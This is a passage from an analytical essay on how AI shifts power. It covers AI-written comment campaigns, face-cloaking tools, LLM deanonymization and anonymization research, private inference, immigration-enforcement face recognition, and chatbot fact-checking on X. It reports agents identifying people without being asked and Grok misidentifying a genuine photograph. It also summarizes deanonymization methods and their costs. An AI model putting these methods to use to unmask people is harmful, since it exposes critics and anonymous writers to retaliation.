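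It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the letters. The original investigation said it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI, and Clevinger has since denied that it used any. An environmental campaigner whom Takemura interviewed doesn't believe him, and CiviClick does offer clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Later accounts leave out this uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes at least 20,000 AI-generated comments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of a bill prompted partly by this case, quotes a coalition of local governments as saying that "many" of the people contacted were unaware of the letters, although the actual number was three.

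The board rejected the rules seven to five, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. District insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the result, since most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article, where he had a reason to exaggerate.

Board members were under a lot of other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, the gas company had lobbied mayors for months, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) quotes one member who wanted to leave the matter to the market and another who said some constituents were ready to run him out of town. In the Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers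 in the Coachella Valley* (2025), a third member cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses.

The district's archive, South Coast AQMD's *Comment letters*, gives some idea of opinion among those who wrote formally. The letters it posted in batches total 856 against the rules and 24 in favour, not counting those it posted singly from residents, cities, manufacturers and environmental groups. CiviClick may have generated some of the 856 too. Still, some of the opposition was clearly real, and the emails probably made it look much larger and more spontaneous than it was. It is unclear whether the emails changed the outcome.

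A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area left better evidence of forgery. An organization that monitors the energy industry obtained 85 emails sent to members of the regional air board through a platform called Speak4. According to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign that used residents identities* (2026), which gives the advocates' account, the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent. The emails went privately to board members, so the public couldn't see or challenge them until someone made a records request.

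### Objector

The British service Objector is closer than CiviClick to what supporters of power-spreading tools have in mind, because it offers residents better arguments rather than offering clients a large number of messages. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, designed it after spending what they estimate was hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. The service scans a planning application, looks for grounds to object and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. The law firm Pinsent Masons says a user with valid grounds can then pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, speeches and video.

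Hannah George told The Negotiator (*‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*) that the AI tool Objector "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford planning consultants. RICS, the professional body for surveyors, accepts that such tools reduce an imbalance, because applicants have long had professional consultants and residents mostly haven't. This is promising by the test of relative gain, especially when a resident needs to make only one sound point, for example about drainage.

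Someone who pays £45 to object, or £99 to a rival service, shows that they care at least that much, whereas using a general chatbot requires no such commitment. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a housing application in the Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from a single resident, all apparently AI-written. They included an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. Another objector accidentally sent the council a complete ChatGPT conversation instead of the finished letter.

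No published comparison seems to show whether Objector's customers stop or improve more developments than other objectors do. Without one, it is hard to say whether the service has shifted power to its customers or only made their letters longer.

### When letters cost nothing

Counting letters helps officials gauge public concern only if widespread concern produces more letters. Suppose a board thinks it equally likely that most residents oppose a rule and that few do. When each letter takes an evening to write, a flood of them arrives in 20% of cases where most people object and 1% of cases where few do. A flood then raises the board's estimate that most people object from 50% to 95% (0.20 ÷ 0.21). Now suppose anyone with a budget can order a flood, so one arrives in 60% of cases where most people object and 50% of cases where few do. The same flood then raises the estimate only to 55%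 (0.60 ÷ 1.10). The numbers are invented, but a flood becomes weaker evidence of widespread opposition whenever the ratio between the two rates shrinks.

Free AI drafting and forgery both make the number of comments a less useful measure of public concern. Free drafting brings in real people who care only a little, while forgery adds letters in the names of people who don't care at all or don't know the letters were sent. But free drafting also brings in people who cared a great deal and couldn't write well or didn't have time. Officials who see only the total can't tell these people from the rest.

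Genuine citizens lose most because they have few other ways to reach officials. If the South Coast board stopped reading its email, the gas company could still send lobbyists and recruit mayors, but a family with an asthmatic child would lose its easiest way to be heard. An official who dislikes a sincere campaign can also dismiss it as AI-written. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the Californian bill, asked in Planning Magazine how a mayor or senator could know "what really matters to the public anymore".

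The sponsors of a mass email campaign gain most from being early. Klink said the South Coast staff weren't used to getting tens of thousands of emails, which is why the emails had an effect. By the tenth such campaign, the emails should no longer sway officials, but the campaigns will have led them to give less weight to everyone's letters. In this case a well-connected consultant adopted the technology first, which doesn't fit Schneier's observation that dissidents tend to adopt new technology before institutions do.

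### Housing and the power to block

Planning raises a further difficulty, because a tool that helps one group of neighbours stop another doesn't obviously spread power. The Georges were ordinary residents facing a complicated system, but so, presumably, were at least some of the people who wanted the mosque.

New housing is the most important example. Most of the people who would live in a new block of flats don't know it yet, and many live outside the area, while the neighbours already know what they stand to lose. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that only about 15% of speakers supported new housing projects. Speakers were also older than other residents and more likely to own their homes. Making it easier to object could therefore strengthen neighbours,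 who are weak compared with a national developer but already have more influence than the tenants and young families who need homes.

Objectors don't have a formal veto. In England a developer whose application is refused can appeal to a government inspector, who can overturn a poorly reasoned refusal, while an objector has no equivalent appeal against an approval. But if objectors send 500 emails, council staff still have to read them, and a long delay can ruin a scheme that the council would eventually have approved. A housing charity or a family building one house often can't wait out a delay the way a large housebuilder with other sites can.

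Supporters of new homes can use chatbots to write letters as easily as objectors can. This might somewhat reduce the imbalance that Einstein and colleagues found, since people with jobs and small children could take part without attending an evening meeting. However, future residents would still have to learn about the application, which drafting tools don't help them do. On present evidence, AI-written objections are most likely to spread power when residents raise a real planning problem against a well-resourced applicant. They are most likely to concentrate power among existing homeowners when they mainly cause delay.

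### Remedies and their costs

California has tried to solve the problem with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law excludes AI systems from the "persons" and "members of the public" entitled to request records and comment on decisions. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), lets people use AI for their own participation if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", and forbids knowingly using AI to fake a person's participation.

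The ban doesn't cover comments forged without AI, and the 2017 forgers needed only a list of names. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick didn't use AI, the ban wouldn't have covered the South Coast emails either, including any sent without consent, although other laws against impersonation might. The law also lets agencies check for AI with tools that large AI companies must provide, but the Assembly committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they may not help with letters. The volume limit would probably apply to the resident with 500 emails. It could also apply to a reporter who uses AI to request the same record from every city in the state. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, wanted to protect this kind of research.

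Identity checks would deal with forged names more directly. The South Coast district has considered a secure portal for comments, and even an automatic email asking each sender to confirm would have caught some of the problems there. Confirmation requests work much better on the day someone comments than months later, when few people answer. But checks don't stop a paid campaign from persuading real people to click and send a comment, and they discourage people who have reason to hide their identity. A tenant may not want her landlord to find her name on a complaint about his building, and an undocumented immigrant may not want to give a government agency an address. California's law on local meetings currently lets people comment under an alias. The zero-knowledge proofs that Buterin recommends could in principle protect both the tenant and the immigrant, though they might still shut out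 someone without a phone or identity papers.

Officials who want to know how many people support a rule would do better to ask a random sample. A thousand answers give a margin of error of about three percentage points, and nobody can improve their side's result by sending more emails. But if people answered at the rate the South Coast senders did, the district would have to contact more than 34,000 people to get a thousand answers, and those who replied might not be typical. A random sample also gives little weight to small groups with a lot at stake. A sample of a thousand from a population of 17 million would include, on average, one person from a neighbourhood of 17,000 beside a busy freeway. Most respondents would also know little about furnaces, which is one argument for structured deliberation instead.

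Officials who judge the arguments and ignore the number of comments come closest to what the law already expects. This approach suits Objector, which is useful for finding a relevant policy, and gives CiviClick's 20,000 emails no more weight than the best one among them. Officials could group repeated points, answer each once and publish how they dealt with it. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, written for services like Objector, would make this easier. Under the guidelines, platforms should produce short submissions with bullet points and a note disclosing the use of AI, must not invent policies or case law, and should prompt users to remove anything they don't understand.

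Judging letters by their arguments disadvantages people whose only message is that they oppose something or can't afford it. A pensioner worried about the price of a new heater has no technical argument to offer, but a board ought to know if a million others are in her position. Before AI, this approach would also have heavily favoured educated writers, but chatbots have weakened that objection. The best combination for a regulator is probably to read letters for their arguments, survey a random sample when the level of support matters, and let people comment anonymously without counting their letters as votes. Elected board members will be tempted to count the letters anyway, since angry constituents can vote them out.

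## Tools for avoiding surveillance and for identifying officials

Commenting anonymously protects a tenant only if her landlord can't work out who she is. AI makes this much easier to work out because it can match faces to names and link unsigned writing to its author. Other AI tools disguise photographs or text, or answer people's questions without letting a company read them. Both kinds of tool matter in the dispute over American immigration enforcement, where federal agents scan people's faces in the street and volunteers try to identify masked agents.

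### Why cloaked photographs stop working

Face recognition needs labelled photographs, and most people have put some online. By early 2020 the company Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photographs. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people alter their photographs slightly before posting them.

A face recognizer turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their features are close. Fawkes alters a user's photograph with a "cloak", a pattern of pixel changes too small for people to notice. It looks for the cloak that brings the photograph's features closest to those of a photograph of another person. A recognizer trained on the cloaked photographs learns the wrong features for the user, so when a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, the recognizer identifies her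 as someone else.

In the original tests, cloaks prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and they always worked against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that cloaking leaves a large gap because people don't control the photographs of them that friends, employers and newspapers post.

People downloaded Fawkes, a tool that cloaks photographs against facial recognition, more than 500,000 times. But *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argued that cloaking can't protect anyone for long, because the user has to act first. Once a company has copied a photograph, the user can't change the cloak, while the company can retrain its recognizer whenever it likes. The old cloak therefore has to fool every recognizer the company trains later.

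Researchers tested two ways for a company to overcome cloaking tools, which alter people's photographs to thwart facial recognition. One was to run the public tools on other people's photographs and train the recognizer to ignore the changes. Cloaks had raised the recognizer's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%, but after retraining it recognized cloaked users as easily as anyone else. The other was to wait for a better recognizer. An updated version of the cloaking tool Fawkes, released in April 2021, completely defeated the recognizer it was designed against but failed against one published a month earlier. Switching to the update also didn't protect people who had already used the old version. When half of a person's photographs had the old cloak and half had the new one, even the recognizer that the update targeted had an error rate of only 6%.

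These tests used tidy pictures of celebrities and one cloaked person at a time, which probably made recognition easier than it is in practice, but the argument about who acts first doesn't depend on that. Even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people, because a company could rely on photographs posted before cloaking existed. Cloaking may also do harm, because some people might post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. A detector built by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues spotted cloaked photographs with 99.8% accuracy, so the police could single out people who had tried to hide. The researchers concluded that people need laws against invasive face recognition rather than better cloaks.

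Covering one's face in front of the camera works better than cloaking photos, because the recognizer's owner has to deploy it before the person chooses how to cover up. A mask also removes information from the picture, while a cloaked photo still contains the whole face, which a better recognizer could identify.

### Naming people from what they write

Like old photographs, old posts are vulnerable because their authors can't take back the copies and later software can extract more information from them. Deanonymization means identifying a person from data that was meant to be anonymous. It used to require structured data, such as film ratings, or hours of an investigator's work.

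In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify anonymous users from their ordinary writing. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web access then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

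In a second experiment, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among some 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the system so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. People were harder to find when they revealed less. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two communities, the system could link 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its answers correct.

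People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying very hard to hide, so these success rates are probably too high for truly anonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a careful attacker should make more wrong guesses about other people. If they are right, wrong names could make up a larger share of the names the agent gives. For example, if it still misidentified 7% of people but correctly identified only 10%, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong.

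Models can avoid some wrong identifications by answering only when they are confident. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups named 47–48% of the people correctly. The six strongest set-ups with web access were right 89–97% of the time when they reported high confidence. Models sometimes came across the right person but named somebody else.

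Model companies can't easily prevent people from using their models to identify others. Lermen and colleagues point out that the work consists of summarizing, searching and ranking, each of which looks innocent on its own. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* by Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), agents linked people to their data even when nobody had asked them to identify anyone. Two of Wen and Li's five best set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Three open-weight models could name 15–28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

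These methods help anyone trying to identify a stranger, including a reporter checking who runs a network of fake accounts, but they help organizations with many targets most. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, a government could investigate 100,000 critics for $100,000 to $400,000. It would probably accept a failure rate that would make the methods useless to someone trying to identify one person.

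### Rewriting text to hide its author

Language models can also remove clues about the author from a text. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess an author's personal details and another rewrite the text until the guesses failed. This protected people better than commercial tools and left the text more useful.

Attackers with web search are harder to stop. Standard anonymizing software looks for names, places and dates, but an unusual job combined with an unusual project can identify someone without any of these. Wen and Li masked names and similar details in 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. The models' average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews.

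*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a more thorough system called AURA. It first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the person. A model then repeatedly rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details. Finally, the system tries several vaguer alternatives to fill the gaps and keeps the version that reveals least. Li, Wen and Li tested AURA on 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had apparently been able to identify, then used three different models to attack each rewritten version.

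| Treatment of the 53 interviews | People still identified, depending on the attacker | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software that masks names and dates | 26–40 | 96% |
| One detailed request to a language model | 23–33 | 97% |
| One brief request to a language model | 11–18 | 87% |
| The method of Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Heavy random word replacement | 0 | 0% |

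AURA gives far better protection than standard software, but it removes about a quarter of the useful content. That loss may not matter to a researcher publishing hundreds of interviews, but it matters more to a nurse who wants to report a dangerous ward, because the details that identify her may be her evidence. AURA also isn't guaranteed to work against later models. Still, a detail that an author has really removed stays removed, so careful rewriting is a better long-term defence than a cloak.

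A person who wants to hide her identity also shouldn't have to send her original text to an AI company. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes this requirement as a contradiction in most earlier systems, and reports that medium-sized models can do about as well as the best commercial ones. AURA worked equally well with a commercial model and with open-weight models, which people can run on their own equipment. So the defence is fairly cheap and doesn't depend on a company's permission. But it only works on text the user hasn't published yet, and an attacker can search everything she has ever posted.

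### Keeping questions private

People also tell chatbots things they would not publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that a court could order the company to hand over users' most sensitive conversations. There are several ways to reduce this exposure.

| Set-up | What the AI company can read | What could still expose the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot account | Her questions, and usually who she is | A court order, a leak or the company's own use of the data |
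| Anonymizing service | Her questions, without her name or internet address | The content and style of the questions |
| Protected hardware | Nothing, if the hardware and software work as promised | A fault in either of them |
| Model on her own device | Nothing | Someone who takes or hacks the device, and any web searches the model makes |

Anonymizing services buy access to a chatbot and pass on their customers' questions. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chatbot's provider could still recognize customers it already knew. They compared anonymous conversations with older ones from identified users, using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. At a setting that wrongly matched 10% of strangers, they could link at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of programmers,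 though that group had only about 30 people. The figure for general users was at most about 10%. Programmers are probably easier to recognize because they keep returning to the same project. Rewriting the questions to disguise their style made almost no difference.

Protected hardware also hides the content of a user's questions. Ordinary encryption covers a question in transit and on disk, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that this protection ends when a model processes the question. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a user can check one: the hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it is running, and the user's software checks this against the published code before sending anything.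 The protection needn't make a chatbot slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the link between the main processor and the AI chip slows a small model by under 7% and a larger one by almost nothing.

A certificate shows which code is running, but both the code and the hardware may have flaws. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes one such design but sets aside physical attacks, compromised suppliers and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. A government is more likely than a burglar to be able to carry these out. Miller also recounts a test in which researchers planted fake secrets in questions to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only on protected hardware.

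For these reasons, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, are cautious in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* about adding AI to encrypted messaging, which relies on mathematics to keep a conversation between its participants. Adding AI also raises a problem of consent that better hardware can't solve. If one person asks an assistant to summarize a group chat, it reads everyone else's messages too.

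Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. He objects to AI companies monitoring their users in the name of safety, according to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026). The objection is serious because a system that reads every conversation to catch a few criminals could also find dissidents. But monitoring is one of the few ways to catch somebody using a commercial model to unmask an anonymous critic, and Lermen and colleagues list it among their possible remedies. A company that can't read its users' conversations can't detect these attempts. The earlier dual-use objection is particularly awkward here, because the same privacy protects both the critic and the person trying to identify her.

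Private assistants could also shield the powerful. Cohere sells its protected service to businesses, which sometimes have misconduct to hide as well as trade secrets. If a minister takes advice from a chatbot that keeps no record, journalists can't request a transcript later. Public bodies can require officials to use systems that keep records, which wouldn't affect citizens.

### Face recognition on both sides of an arrest

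Both sides of the American dispute over immigration enforcement have used face recognition, but with very different equipment. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents used technology built for border checks to identify migrants, activists and protesters in the street. In 2026 the agency planned to extend it to local police, and Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies might get an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the total at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states, and the size of the database at 250 million. Some local police already had access by June, according to Anderson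 (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

Many U.S. immigration agents began wearing masks in 2025. That August, Politico reported on ICE List, a project in which volunteers with ordinary computers work to identify them. Dominick Skinner, the activist in the Netherlands who runs the project, said volunteers had used AI to help identify at least 20 masked agents. The AI generated a likely complete face from a partly covered one, and the volunteers searched online for matching photographs.

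The agents' app is much more reliable than the volunteers' software because an agent usually has a clear photograph of an uncovered face and an official database to compare it with. The app still makes mistakes, and 404 Media reported in January 2026 that it had given two different wrong names for one detained woman. The volunteers' software has to invent the part of the face behind the mask, so its picture may look convincing but show an innocent person or someone who doesn't exist.

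In January 2026, an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, an American citizen, in her car in Minneapolis. People online used AI to replace the agent's mask with an invented face in images of the scene, and a name began to circulate with the altered images. NPR and other outlets reported that strangers then accused two men who shared that name, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri. Neither was involved in the shooting. The *Star Tribune* identified the real agent from court records of an earlier incident.

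Later that month, Border Patrol agents in the same city killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Officials described him as an armed threat, but bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone as the agents approached. ProPublica later named the two agents who fired, citing government records. In both cases, phone cameras and documents did far more than AI to establish what happened and who was responsible. AI may be more useful for jobs that don't require guessing at a face, such as sorting hundreds of clips by time and place.

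### Apps, and the companies that can remove them

ICEBlock, the best-known app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, didn't need AI. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, released it in April 2025. Users could mark where they had seen agents, and the app alerted other users within five miles. It had more than a million users by October, when Attorney General Pam Bondi said Apple had removed it from the App Store at her department's demand. Apple told Aaron that the app could help people harm officers. Google removed similar apps from its store.

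The government could point to a September attack in which a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. The FBI said he had searched for apps that tracked agents. Aaron replied that nobody needs an app to find a government building, which is a fair answer about that attack but a weaker one about agents working in the street. An alert can help a frightened family stay indoors, a protester find agents to film, or an attacker ambush them, and the developer can't tell how it will be used.

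Apple also removed Eyes Up, which collected videos of arrests. That removal is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a video of last week's arrest doesn't show where agents are today. Meanwhile, 404 Media found in November 2025 that Google's store was offering a government app that let local police scan faces for immigration enforcement.

App stores are an unusually effective point of control because most American iPhone owners have no practical way to install an app that Apple has rejected. To act against ICEBlock, the government only had to persuade Apple, which has many other interests at stake in Washington. It didn't need to convince a judge that the app was illegal or find its million users. Websites are harder to remove, but other companies control how people find them. WIRED reported in January 2026 that Meta was blocking links to ICE List on its platforms.

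Aaron sued in December 2025, arguing that the government had violated his right to free speech. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a company to drop a speaker but may not coerce it. Bondi's description of her request as a demand helps Aaron's argument, but Apple may say that it was simply applying its own rules. Even if Aaron wins, the app will have been missing from the store during some of the largest enforcement operations.

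### Safety, accountability and masks

Officials' fears of being identified have some basis. In September 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged three women with following an agent home and revealing the address online. A published name can lead to a home address within minutes, which also exposes relatives who took no part in any arrest. An agent whose name appears on a list by mistake has no good way to get it removed from every copy.

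The scale of the danger to officers is less certain. The Department of Homeland Security said that assaults on ICE officers had risen by more than 1,000%. NPR and Colorado Public Radio found in court records that charges for assaulting federal officers had risen by about 25% through mid-September 2025, compared with the year before. Charges don't capture every assault or threat, but the gap is large enough to give reason to question the official figure.

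The case for identifying agents begins with their power to use force and take away people's freedom. ProPublica counted more than 170 American citizens whom immigration agents had held by October 2025. Someone who wants to file a complaint needs to know which agent it concerns, and that is very hard to find out when the agent wears a mask and shows no name or number. Masks can also endanger the public. The FBI warned in 2025 that criminals were posing as immigration agents to rob and kidnap people, and it urged real agents to identify themselves clearly.

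California banned most law enforcement officers, including federal agents, from wearing masks on duty. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked the ban for federal agents, ruling that it discriminated against the federal government by exempting the state's own police. At that stage she left in place a separate requirement to show identification. Other states continued to pursue similar laws. *States Try to Unmask ICE Agents. Feds Are Fighting Back* (Park, 2026) describes legislation in New York and elsewhere, and the federal government's attempts to stop it. Government lawyers cited a project that claimed to identify agents by their faces. Park summarizes WIRED's reporting that the project was an artwork about surveillance and couldn't identify anyone. Exaggerated claims about what citizens can do with AI can therefore be used to argue for letting officials conceal their identities.

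Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed making it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Democratic senators proposed requiring immigration agents to show identification and leave their faces uncovered. Blackburn's bill would cover someone who publishes a name to help others attack an agent, but if courts interpreted intent broadly, it could also threaten a newspaper that names an agent who shot somebody.

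### What each side can do with a name

On present evidence, face recognition strengthens the state more than the citizen. The government has better photographs and a larger database, and its agents can detain someone as soon as the app gives them a name. A citizen who identifies an agent has no such power, but can write to the agency, call a reporter or look for a lawyer. The lawyer may not get far, because the Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue federal officers for damages. In 2022 it refused to let an innkeeper sue a Border Patrol agent whom he accused of using excessive force.

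Text deanonymization seems to favour the state for similar reasons, although cheap tools also help stalkers and harassers, who aren't powerful in any usual sense. Anonymizing software and AI models that run on people's own devices are more promising. A large agency already has secure computers and lawyers to protect its documents, so a model on a cheap laptop probably adds more to a citizen's privacy than to the agency's. This judgment rests on how the tools work, because nobody seems to have measured whether people who use them actually avoid exposure or retaliation.

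Visible numbers worn by officials would meet most of the need for accountability without AI. In October 2025 a federal judge in Chicago, Sara Ellis, ordered agents there to display identification after complaints about their treatment of protesters and journalists. A number lets a court find out who made an arrest without giving strangers a name to search for. It also removes much of the reason to guess officials' identities from their faces, which would have spared the shop owner in Missouri. But a number is useful only if the agency keeps accurate records of who wore it and someone outside the agency can force the agency to reveal the name.

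## Fact-checking on X by chatbots and AI-written notes

Fact-checkers try to stop false claims like the wrong names that circulated after the Minneapolis shooting. A politician or celebrity can put a false claim in front of millions of people. Readers who doubted it used to have to wait for a journalist or fact-checking organization to investigate, and most claims were never checked. A tool that lets any reader check any claim could strengthen ordinary people against anyone with a large audience, as long as its answers are mostly right and nobody powerful can manipulate them.

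Readers on X, formerly Twitter, can check posts with two tools. They can ask a chatbot about a post and get a public reply, or they can use Community Notes, the volunteer-written corrections that Buterin cites as an example of d/acc. X displays a note under a post if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have written some of these notes. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI runs both X and Grok, the chatbot built into X.

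### Asking Grok

A reader can type "@grok is this true?" under a post, and Grok replies in the same thread. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median wait of 59 seconds.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots on X. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate such posts inaccurate.

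When people asked Grok and Perplexity about the same post, the two bots' answers agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false. Renault and colleagues also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers can rent came closer to the professionals' ratings than the bot on X did, so X users weren't getting the best answers the technology allowed.

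Wack and Warren summarize a later revision of the same research, which covered 188 posts. In it, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap had almost disappeared, but more than half of the change came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with one another, so it isn't good evidence that Grok had improved. The results are also for models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

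Clear verdicts seem more dependable than the average answer. Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. Leaving aside claims it couldn't resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Two models can still make the same mistake, especially if they draw on the same websites.

Mistakes are hardest to avoid in fast-moving news, when there may be no reliable report for a chatbot to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. In July 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Grok told people that a new photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. Readers repeated the false claim and called for others to flag the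 genuine photograph as misinformation. The error hurt people with very little power by discrediting evidence of their situation.

Grok's better answers often depend on human fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes answered questions about Iran accurately by citing Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organization that published 92 checks and investigations in less than six weeks of war in 2026. A chatbot can bring this work to readers who wouldn't have looked for it, but it can't replace the fact-checkers.

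### Effects on what people believe

Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether AI fact-checks change minds. Reading the fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. The same correction may therefore persuade fewer people because of who owns the chatbot.

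*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an earlier experiment with less encouraging results. A model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but showing people its answers didn't make them significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas showing them human-written checks did. The model also made people doubt true headlines that it had wrongly called false. The two experiments used different models and materials, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results is due to better AI.

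A good fact-checker also needs to confirm true claims. Wack and Warren studied 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a definite verdict and found that it judged 51.4% of them true. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations. In a large collection of their verdicts, only 8% of claims were rated true. A quick confirmation from Grok could help a local newspaper with an accurate but surprising story more than corrections to other people's posts would. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. The rest mostly referred to unnamed reports, which don't help readers check Grok's verdict.

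### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards content approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then tries to explain every rating with a simple formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

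Here μ is the mean of all ratings. The rater term iᵤ is high for someone who likes most notes. The note term iₙ is high for a note that people like more than expected from their viewpoints. The last term, the product of the rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ, is positive when the two have the same sign.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. It has no data on how anyone votes, but Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint number closely follows political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) measure helpfulness by the note term, because a high value means that raters with diverse views liked the note. X displays a note if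 this term passes a threshold.

An invented example shows why a popular note can fail. Suppose the overall mean is 0.4, the threshold is 0.40, every rater term is zero, and the viewpoint is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 90, with an average rating of 1.0 | 50, with an average rating of 0.9 |
| Right-leaning raters | 10, with an average rating of 0.1 | 50, with an average rating of 0.8 |
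| Average of all ratings | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Note term (iₙ) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

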